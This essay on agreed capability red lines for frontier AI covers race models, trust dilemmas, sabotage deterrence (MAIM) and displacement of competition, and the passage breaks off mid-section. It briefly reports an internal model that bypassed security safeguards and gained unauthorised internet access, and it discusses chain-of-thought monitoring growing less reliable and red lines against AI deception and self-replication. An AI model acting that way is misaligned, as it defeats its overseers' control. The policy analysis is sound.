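# Agreed limits on dangerous AI capabilities, and whether they move competition elsewhere

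## What capability red lines are and what they are meant to prevent

A capability red line is a stated level of AI ability that developers of frontier models promise never to cross, or not to cross until named safeguards exist. Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, and their developers may be companies or states. Scientists and campaigners have asked for such limits since 2024, and in November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, called for limits that would apply to their competitors as well as themselves.

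Suppose that the main American and Chinese companies agree not to train any model that could carry out a damaging cyberattack without human help, and that all of them keep their word. They would still be rivals, and they would still have the engineers and computers they would have used for that work. They might turn to safer products. They might also build models that find flaws in software and leave the attack itself to a person, which the agreement allows. Their governments, now less afraid that a clash in cyberspace will get out of hand, might break into each other's networks more often. Whether such an agreement reduces the danger or moves it to activities the agreement does not cover depends on what the parties have limited, how firmly they have committed themselves and which danger is being considered.

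### What a limit can apply to

Existing rules and proposals limit the uses of AI, the behaviour of AI systems, their capabilities, or the inputs needed to build them.

The European Union's AI Act restricts how people may use AI tools for video surveillance. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight other members of an expert council cite this as an example of a limit on use. They note that such limits typically work after the fact, by penalizing people who break them. A company can therefore build a very capable surveillance model without breaking the rule, which applies only when somebody uses the model for a forbidden purpose.

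A limit on behaviour restricts what the system itself does, whatever its user has asked for. Russell and his colleagues give the example of an AI agent that must not spy on people through webcams, even when spying would help it meet a legitimate request. Regulators can enforce such a limit partly in advance, for instance by requiring safeguards in the design. The system may still be capable of the forbidden behaviour, as long as it never engages in it.

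Limits on capability go further and concern what a system can do at all. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives a detailed example in which the "tripwire" capability is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer whose model has this ability must be able to stop determined users from extracting the advice and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft by terrorists. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even store the model.

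The inputs to an AI model are easier to measure than its abilities, and computing power is the input usually proposed. In the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) asked governments to register training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration would prompt scrutiny, but a developer could still train a model of any size once it had registered the run. A cap on computing power would become less effective over time if developers learned to get the same ability from less of it. Experts raised this problem at a London meeting in December 2025, which The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises.

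A small change of wording can turn a rule about what AI systems do into a rule about what they are able to do. In the World Economic Forum article, AI systems must not copy themselves autonomously. The IDAIS scientists wanted no system to be *able* to copy itself without human approval and help. A model that could copy itself but reliably refrained would satisfy the first rule and break the second. The difference matters for competition because a rule on behaviour lets rivals keep racing to build the most capable model, as long as each keeps its own model in check. A rule on capability restricts the race itself, so it gives developers a stronger motive to look for a way round it.

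Red lines also differ in whether they limit building a model or releasing it. Some participants in the London meeting wanted to bar the public release of any system able to shift beliefs, or make users romantically attached to it, on a scale that threatens many users' autonomy. This limit depends on what a model can do but restricts only its release, so a company could still keep such a model for its own use.

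Russell and his colleagues add that a workable red line should be clear enough to measure, forbid something obviously unacceptable, and apply everywhere. Several of their own examples do not meet these criteria. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. Their ban on physical attacks by AI systems has a possible exception for regulated military use. Participants in London expected governments and companies to claim similar exceptions on national security grounds, and to argue that superficial human oversight was enough to comply. Such exceptions and vague terms create less restricted areas, meaning activities that a limit leaves free or covers only weakly.

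### One-sided promises, conditional promises and binding agreements

A developer can hold back alone. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company would delay the pretraining (the first, general stage of training on large amounts of data) of its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and asked for nothing in return. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, he called the delay "substantial" because American developers are usually at most a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A one-sided promise is weak for the same reason, since six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, and a rival that does not also delay can use them to catch up.

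A conditional promise takes the form "we will hold back if our rivals do the same". It removes the disadvantage of going first, but it has no effect until the rivals accept, and then each party needs a way to know whether the others are complying. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that come close to this form, since he asked developers to commit together. He did not name a first limit or a date for it.

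The "if-then commitments" that the Carnegie Endowment primer describes are also conditional: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The condition is the model's capability, regardless of what rivals do. Such a commitment is still a one-sided promise if a company makes it alone.

In a binding agreement, the parties must answer to one another or to a regulator, and a breach has consequences, so many signatures alone do not make an agreement binding. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump described it as "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* points out. Legislation would bind companies more firmly, and Amodei has asked for some. *We Must Pace the Frontier,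 Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. But one country's law leaves developers beyond its reach free to carry on, unless other states pass similar laws. Amodei argues against a complete halt partly because of such developers. He considers a halt infeasible, and he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

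### Calls for red lines from 2024 to 2026

The IDAIS statement came out of a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories, among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. They proposed five red lines:

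- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create others of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
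- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able consistently to mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system can do, while the one on power seeking concerns what it does and the one on weapons concerns mainly how much help people get from it. The other lines depend on the one on deception, because tests are of little use on a system that can fool the testers. The signatories wanted developers to bear the burden of proof. They also wanted countries to earn access to global markets by adopting domestic rules that pass an international audit.

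The scientists then presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Later that year, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* asked developers to show their domestic authorities that their systems would not cross such lines. Neither text was binding on any company or government.

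Two months after the Beijing meeting, companies made their own commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had sixteen original signatories. Most were American, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates also signed. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. If mitigations could not keep the risks below its thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

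That language is strong, and it covers development as well as release. But each company was to define its own thresholds, with input from its home government where appropriate. The Seoul commitments were therefore closer to sixteen separate promises than to a shared red line, and a company could keep its promise by setting its threshold high. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop, but did not yet set, shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

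In September 2025, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The dangers they listed ranged from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. They left the hardest part of the work, choosing the particular lines, to later negotiation, which no doubt helped to collect signatures.

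The meeting in London that December showed how hard it is to draw these lines. It brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff of frontier AI companies and national AI safety institutes. They discussed seven areas, from child safety to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Future Society warns that the group did not fully agree on the lines it reports. On self-improvement, the subject of the first Beijing line, participants observed that developers already used AI systems to train and improve other AI systems. This progress is continuous, so any line will look arbitrary to somebody.

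By November 2026, companies that the limits would bind were proposing them. Pachocki published his proposal on the 22nd, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed it. On the 30th, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* about limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The same day, Amodei called for rules that would block companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

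### What counts as top-end escalation

These texts focus mainly on the risks that somebody will misuse a model, for instance to make a weapon, or that its developers will lose control of it. Rivalry increases both risks because a developer that fears falling behind has less time for precautions. It can also cause harm directly if states fight over AI. Top-end escalation means that rivals drive each other towards the most dangerous outcomes, either by racing to build systems they cannot control or by attacking each other to stop such systems.

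Much competition falls outside what red lines are meant to prevent. Altman and Brockman argue that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. A price war between two AI companies hurts their shareholders but benefits their customers. It matters here only if it has other effects, such as leading a company short of money to cut its safety staff. Among companies, escalation at the top typically takes the form of an unsafe launch, in which a firm trains or releases a model before the safeguards are ready because it expects a rival to do so first.

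States can escalate in that way too, when they build AI themselves or press their companies to hurry. Unlike a company, a government might also sabotage or bomb a rival's data centre if it believed the rival was close to finishing a decisive system there. The danger would then come from retaliation, and would be just as great if the model turned out to be harmless.

A single red line may not affect all of this in the same direction. An agreement that prevents unsafe launches might lead companies to compete harder on price, which would be an acceptable trade-off. An agreement between states might remove a motive for attacking a data centre if each can verify that the other complies. If neither can, suspicion of cheating could give them a new motive to attack.

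### The stability–instability paradox

The fear that preventing major conflicts encourages smaller ones comes from the study of nuclear weapons. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the idea in a 1965 essay, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror", and scholars now call it the stability–instability paradox. When two states can each destroy the other, neither can gain from an all-out war, so such a war becomes less likely. Each also knows that the other will be anxious to keep a small conflict from growing. This makes small conflicts less risky to start, and therefore more likely. In the standard example, the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided open war with each other while backing opposing sides in Vietnam, Angola and Nicaragua.

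The worry that limits on AI will push rivalry elsewhere contains two separate claims. The first is displacement, which means that a limit causes money, staff or computing power to move into a less restricted area. For example, a company that may not make its models more capable in one respect puts its researchers to work on another. The second is emboldening, which means that low-level provocation increases because each side thinks provocation is less likely to escalate. For example, a government that trusts an agreement to prevent the worst might steal a rival's model weights. It might also engage in probing, which means taking small steps to find out how far it can push a rival or a rule without a serious response.

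Snyder's paradox is about rivals becoming emboldened, whereas displacement is ordinary economics. Displacement requires only a limit that is burdensome to obey and another area to compete in, not any belief about what a rival will do. It should show up in budgets, hiring and the use of computers, and emboldening in how rivals treat each other. Either can happen without the other, so a finding that money has moved doesn't show whether anyone has become more aggressive.

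The nuclear analogy may not hold for AI. Nuclear states already have the weapons and refrain from using them, whereas developers under a capability red line would refrain from building. Fear of retaliation restrains nuclear states even without an agreement, but a red line would depend on a promise that a developer might be able to break undetected. Most frontier developers are also companies, which compete for customers and have no armies. An agreement could embolden rivals only if they believed it had made the worst outcomes unlikely and if provoking each other at some lower level was worthwhile. An agreement that nobody trusted would be unlikely to embolden anyone, though it could still shift work elsewhere for as long as the parties obeyed it.

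## The case that agreed limits make the most dangerous competition safer

People who favour agreed limits think developers take unwanted risks because they cannot count on their rivals to avoid the same risks. A limit that holds for everyone removes this reason to rush, and between states it may also remove a reason to attack.

### Why caution puts a company at a disadvantage

A research strategy that makes sense for one AI company may be a mistake for all of them together. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that the company concentrates its research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, because he sees no other way for it to stay at the frontier. But he added that he did not mean to endorse a great acceleration of research as "the right collective action" (Pachocki 2026, *An Alien Mind*).

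He believes that no company has solved alignment (getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI has mainly monitored its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. The company's evaluations indicate that it can rely on this less and less, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything out.

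Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common "until shared safety bars are established". Such bars would be if-then commitments that apply to every developer. They would turn companies' own policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, into requirements for going further. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

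OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman gave the commercial version of the argument on 30 November. They called for common industry standards so that a company that takes longer to test and secure its systems does not fall behind faster competitors, as the Indian newspaper Business Standard reported. In September, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

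That is the company's own account, and a company that wants rules to bind its competitors has an interest in saying that caution puts it at a disadvantage. The reasoning is still plausible. Suppose a company needs three months to secure a new model and its closest competitor is two months behind. If only the company delays its launch to do this work, the competitor can launch first. If both have to meet the same security standard, the competitor needs time for the same work, and the company keeps its lead.

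A shared standard affects competitors differently, though. The leader faces it first, and if nobody yet knows how to meet it, the others catch up while the leader waits. This gives the leader a reason to want an easy standard and its competitors a reason to want a strict one.

A limit could also leave everybody less safe if it stopped careful developers from building the models needed for defence while a careless developer carried on. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is only a short time to secure critical systems with the best models available. He does not think this excuses recklessness.

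### A race between two teams

A simple model shows how rivals can end up with less safety than either wants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that developing human-level AI is faster and easier without regard for its safety. For the danger that competition will lead programmers to loosen restraints, it cites *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which models AI development as a race. One can solve such a model by hand when there are two teams.

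Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Each also has a capability drawn at random between 0 and m, with every value equally likely. Neither team knows its own capability or the other's when it chooses. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the higher capability minus safety wins. The winner's system is safe with probability equal to the winner's s. Otherwise, both teams suffer a disaster.

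The teams' choices depend on what they want. Let a safe win be worth 1 to the winner, a disaster 0 to everybody, and a safe win by the rival 1 − e, where e is the team's hostility to its rival. A team with an e of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an e of 1 regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

Now suppose that both teams have chosen the same s, and one of them considers raising it by a tiny amount, d. It wins half of all races, and those wins become safer by d, so it gains d/2. But it now loses the races that it would have won by less than d, which happen with probability d/m. In each of these it gives up a win worth s and gets a rival's win worth s(1 − e), a loss of s × e. Extra safety pays as long as d/2 is more than (d/m) × s × e. When the two are equal, neither team wants to move, and this gives

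s = m/(2e)

or full safety, s = 1, wherever the formula gives more than 1.

With m = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose a safety of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. If a regulator enforces a minimum of 0.8, each team would still prefer to go lower, because slightly less safety would improve its chance of winning by enough to outweigh the added risk of disaster. Both therefore stay at the minimum, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Each team still wins half of the races, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.40. The limit benefits both teams even though neither places any value on the other's success. Less hostility would also help, since at e = 0.5 both teams choose full safety without a regulator.

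It matters, too, what the teams know about each other. If both know both capabilities before they choose, the team behind can win only by cutting its precautions, and the leader has to follow it down. The team behind ends up at the lowest safety that the rules allow, and the leader keeps as much extra safety as its lead permits. Without a minimum, the leader's safety equals its lead, which averages one third. For m = 1 and e = 1, the average chance of disaster is then:

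| | Neither team knows any capability | Both teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 50% | 67% |
| Enforced minimum of 0.8 | 20% | 4% |

When developers can see each other's progress, a race without limits becomes more dangerous, but a race with an enforced safety minimum becomes safer. A team that knows it is ahead can use its lead to work on safety, because the team behind cannot overtake it by going below the minimum. If real races work this way, developers should not open their work to each other without also agreeing on a limit.

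The table also bears on an argument for racing made in 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. In the model, a large lead does improve safety, but no team can be sure of getting one, and when both try, they may stay close together. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner also assumed that China would not start a war before the United States had finished, and that the American government would care about a safety regime once it was ahead.

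These percentages are illustrations. Nobody has measured m or e for real developers, and no regulator can observe that a developer's safety level is 0.8. The model also leaves out much of what real developers do. It has a single race with a single prize, so no company makes money by selling a weaker AI system. In the model, more precaution always means less speed, whereas Pachocki finds that progress on alignment has usually come with general progress in AI. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system using people's judgements of its answers and was key to the first AI assistants.

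The model gives the teams nothing else to compete over, which is its most important omission for this question. They cannot move staff to a less restricted area, steal from each other or attack each other. The model can therefore support the claim that an enforced limit makes a dangerous race safer, but it has no bearing on displacement or emboldening.

### Attacking before a rival wins

Unlike the trailing team in the two-team race, a state that falls behind has options other than losing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could lead to war before any state had built it.

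The argument starts from two assumptions that advocates of an American race also make: the first state to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to protect their own survival. If the United States were close to building superintelligence, the new system might find a way to disable the nuclear weapons with which China could retaliate, leaving China at America's mercy. China's leaders would therefore have a reason to act while their weapons still worked. They might attack American data centres or chip factories, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war.

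China could also try to steal the model. If espionage works, China can keep pace with the United States, and if it fails, China has a stronger motive to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this dilemma. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no race to win. The United States might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely given the buildings, energy and supply chains such a project needs. Or China might believe it could still come first, which implies a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

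A verified limit on superintelligence would remove the motive for a preventive attack, because each state could see that the other was not about to build it. This benefit does not depend on whether superintelligence would escape human control. China would fear a system that perfectly obeyed the American government just as much as one that escaped control, and perhaps more.

There is little evidence that a state would attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but the players in a war game do not put their own cities at risk. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give three reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Policymakers have never seen superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine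 China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed state over an activity that looks harmless.

The same paper also gives reasons for concern. The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and leaders might do the same to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think this would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a crisis there could turn into a war even without AI. A state that fears being disarmed can also be quick to shoot in a crisis, whether or not its fear is justified.

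The danger of preventive war will probably stay small until leaders take superintelligence seriously, and it could then grow quickly. An agreement reached early would have little to prevent at first, but governments that waited until they were alarmed might have little time to negotiate one and set up a way to verify compliance.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public words and behaviour, and they warn that American talk of a race could push it into one. They expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research, and in sharing its results, than in capability limits. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons,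 because it did not want its enemy to lose control of its weapons.

### Whether each side would rather hold back

If two states face a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence instead presents a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

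They illustrate the difference with numbers. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives these payoffs only if one reads the column player's number first.) So a state that is sure the other will hold back does the same, because 10 is better than 2, while a state that is sure the other will race also races, because 1 is better than 0.

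Most governments would be in between. Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). A state does better by holding back whenever p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that even far from perfect verification could make cooperation possible.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value were 9 rather than 2, a state would have to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back. If it were more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough without some penalty for racing.

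Katzke and Futerman have three reasons for putting the value so low. A state trying to win might provoke a war. It might also lose control of its system. They argue that superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which would leave its developers very little time to learn how to control it. Finally, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. This would make a coup far more likely to succeed, so an American victory might end American democracy.

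A government that discounts these dangers will value victory more highly, but even one that takes them seriously may race. In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome just as bad, so it races. If an agreement with inspections reduced the 20% to 5%, holding back would become the safer choice, even though the government's goals had not changed.

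The two-team race has features of both games. If the teams could choose only between a safety of 0.8 and one of 0.5, they would be in a trust dilemma. If one team dropped to 0.5 while the other stayed at 0.8, its expected payoff would fall from 0.40 to 0.38, because it would win more races but more of its wins would end in disaster. But if it dropped only to 0.69, its payoff would rise to 0.42, and the chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 27%. Rivals who don't want to abandon a limit may therefore still be tempted to violate it slightly.

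Companies are probably closer to a prisoner's dilemma than states are. A company that breaks an agreed limit alone may win customers and investment, and is unlikely to face a military attack. If something goes badly wrong, it bears only a small part of the harm. A regulator's power to punish breaches therefore matters more between companies, while between states, assurance that the other side is complying may do much to secure compliance.

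That assurance may be harder to get than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They cite the arms control scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that treaties are rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens a state's security. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, since a project would need enormous data centres and be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell models from the same line of research that may lead to superintelligence, so an inspector may struggle to tell a forbidden training run from one for a future commercial product. Katzke and Futerman also note that checking would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

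### Restraint held by threat

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to restrain each other even without a treaty. They reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want some of the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would fear the other's secret work. They warn that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. But they think a state would hold back if it expected a rival to wreck its project before it was finished. They call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

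They argue that the threat is credible because large AI projects are hard to protect. Above-ground data centres currently have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Putting them underground would add several years to construction and raise a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could still use hackers or insiders, or attack during construction.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the most severe:

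1. Espionage: agents spy on an AI developer's communications, facilities and staff devices.
2. Covert sabotage: they steal model weights, secretly degrade training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattack: they delete code, or disable data centres and power plants in a way that the victim can see.
4. Physical attack: armed forces strike data centres or the power plants that supply them.
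5. Broader hostilities: the state attacks many data centres on a large scale or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Both sides should know the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes an attack on a training run for the start of a general war. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build data centres far from cities and leave them unfortified. They compare this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other's missiles. Inspections would help a state tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers.

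A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state strikes first to stop a project it regards as an imminent threat. MAIM can therefore be stable only if states judge each other's projects reasonably well.

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can reliably track a rival's progress in AI. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that chips, computing power and data centres may be a poor guide to it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. A breakthrough might also come faster than intelligence agencies could confirm it, and they would have to watch many companies at many sites. Spying is also dangerous because an agent sent to monitor a rival's work can steal it.

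Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. Arnold imagines that China stockpiles chips for a national cloud-computing service and the United States mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence. The United States might then sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. If it overlooked a powerful new Chinese model design, it might not act, and China would reach superintelligence first. Each side also has a reason to attack even earlier because it knows the other may attack on the basis of poor information.

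Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. They also question whether a threat of sabotage would be believable. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the American government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would therefore have to risk nuclear war to stop an American project, and the Americans might then rebuild it.

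Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does have a usable red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development fully autonomously. They think disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation without human help. They say most projections give such a process months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

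Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they would use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Governments could clarify their red lines through regular talks. If talks failed, a mild act of sabotage could show a rival that it had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja regard poor visibility as a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposals.

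They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM, but a policy of striking early makes each mistake more harmful. The power grid is also an easier case than AI research, since everybody notices a blackout, whereas developers can automate research gradually. OpenAI's plans show how hard the proposed line would be to apply. Pachocki puts an automated AI researcher at the top of the company's priorities, along with ways to keep people involved in the work. Whether this would count as an intelligence recursion depends on how much those people actually decided, which a foreign intelligence service could hardly judge from outside.

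MAIM would also make some hostile acts routine, since a state might steal model weights or spoil training runs to prevent something worse. This would do little to reassure anyone who fears that making the most dangerous competition safer emboldens rivals in lesser conflicts. Hendrycks and Khoja see these threats as a path to formal agreements, because a state that fears sabotage has a reason to accept inspection. Under an agreement, a government that suspects a rival could ask to inspect first, instead of having to choose between waiting and attacking on incomplete evidence. A rival that has kept its word could use the inspection to prove it.

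## The case that limits push rivals to compete and probe where rules are weaker

Under a real limit, unlike in the race model, developers can move their staff and computers to other work (displacement), and states may provoke each other more freely (emboldening). The sizes of these two effects depend on different factors, so each needs its own argument.

### Where the work could go

If a treaty caps the computing power a developer may use for pretraining, the developer can still use its chips for post-training (the later stages that shape a model's reasoning and behaviour) or give a finished model more computing time for each answer. The cap also makes research on efficiency more valuable, because it lets the developer do more with a fixed allowance of computing power. This shift towards efficiency weakens the cap itself, since developers can then train more capable models without exceeding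 it.

A limit on capability closes these routes, at least in principle. A model that can carry out a damaging cyberattack on its own breaks the rule, however its developer trained it. Rivals would then have to compete on capabilities that the rule does not cover. If it covers only general-purpose frontier models, for example, armed forces could pay for narrow systems, such as one that picks targets for drones. A narrow system is probably less likely to escape human control, but it could still make a war deadlier.

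If a limit covered only the release of models, companies might put more of their work into models they keep to themselves. Rivals would then know less about what a company could do, and might overestimate its lead and hurry to catch up.

Some of the work that limits displace would go into winning customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. Companies could keep competing over those applications, so the proposal deliberately leaves somewhere for displaced work to go.

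The *Introduction* to a Texas National Security Review roundtable on new military technologies describes a comparable shift in Ukraine. Early in the war, Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert, which many people took as a warning to NATO not to intervene. The American government kept supporting Ukraine but became more cautious about sending advanced weapons, which slowed deliveries. Ukraine put more effort into its own cruise missiles and heavy drones. Nuclear deterrence may therefore have pushed the fighting towards newer technologies. But Ukraine had not agreed to any limit, and because it was fighting for its survival, it had a stronger motive to find a substitute than a company that cannot train one kind of model.

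### How much of the work moves

A simple contest shows why limits can move anywhere from none to all of the competition elsewhere. Two equal rivals compete for a top prize worth 12, which stands for the most dangerous capability, and a lesser prize worth 4. Each rival puts effort x into the top prize and effort y into the lesser one, and its share of each prize equals its share of the total effort put into that prize.

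Suppose first that both kinds of work draw on the same staff and computers, and that each rival's cost is (x + y)²/2. Every extra unit of effort then costs more than the last, whichever prize it is for. When the rivals make equal efforts, a little more effort on the top prize brings in 3/x per unit, and a little more on the lesser prize brings in 1/y. The cost of either is x + y per unit. Neither rival wants to change anything when

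3/x = 1/y = x + y

which gives x = 1.5 and y = 0.5.

Now suppose a regulator caps x at 0.5. Both rivals would like to do more, so both stay at the cap. Each is now exerting less effort in total, which makes the next unit of effort easier, so each puts more into the lesser prize until 1/y = 0.5 + y, at a y of about 0.78. The cap has removed 1 unit of each rival's effort from the top prize. Of that, 0.28 units, or 28%, have moved to the lesser prize, and each rival saves the rest. They still divide both prizes equally, and each rival's net payoff rises from 6 to about 7.2.

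The result changes if work on the two prizes does not share resources. If the cost is x²/2 for the top prize plus y²/2 for the lesser one, a cap on x does not change the cost of y, so no effort moves. If each rival instead has a budget of 2 that it cannot save or use for anything else, every unit the cap removes from the top prize goes to the lesser one.

| How the work is paid for | Top prize: effort before and after the cap | Lesser prize: effort before and after the cap | Share of removed effort that moves |
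|---|---|---|---|
| Separate costs | 1.73, then 0.5 | 1, then 1 | 0% |
| Shared, rising costs | 1.5, then 0.5 | 0.5, then 0.78 | 28% |
| Fixed budget of 2 | 1.5, then 0.5 | 0.5, then 1.5 | 100% |

These numbers are made up, so 28% is not an estimate for AI. The example shows that displacement depends on whether forbidden and permitted work share resources. Chips a company already owns are close to a fixed budget, since they lose value while idle and can run many kinds of training. Researchers can also change subjects, though an expert on cyberattacks may be of limited use in drug design. A specialised laboratory may have no other use.

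Displacement will probably be greatest soon after a limit takes effect, when companies have already bought their chips and hired their staff. Later they can order fewer chips, and investors who were hoping for the largest payoff may move their money out of AI. A government can more easily keep its whole budget within AI, for instance by moving it to a military programme.

The contest also leaves out how the lesser prize affects everyone else. In the table, effort moved to cheaper translation software counts the same as effort moved to more effective cyberweapons, although the first is plainly more welcome.

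### Why a safer top might invite provocation

Snyder argued that a stable nuclear balance could make smaller wars more likely. The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart had already made a similar point about the hydrogen bomb in 1954.

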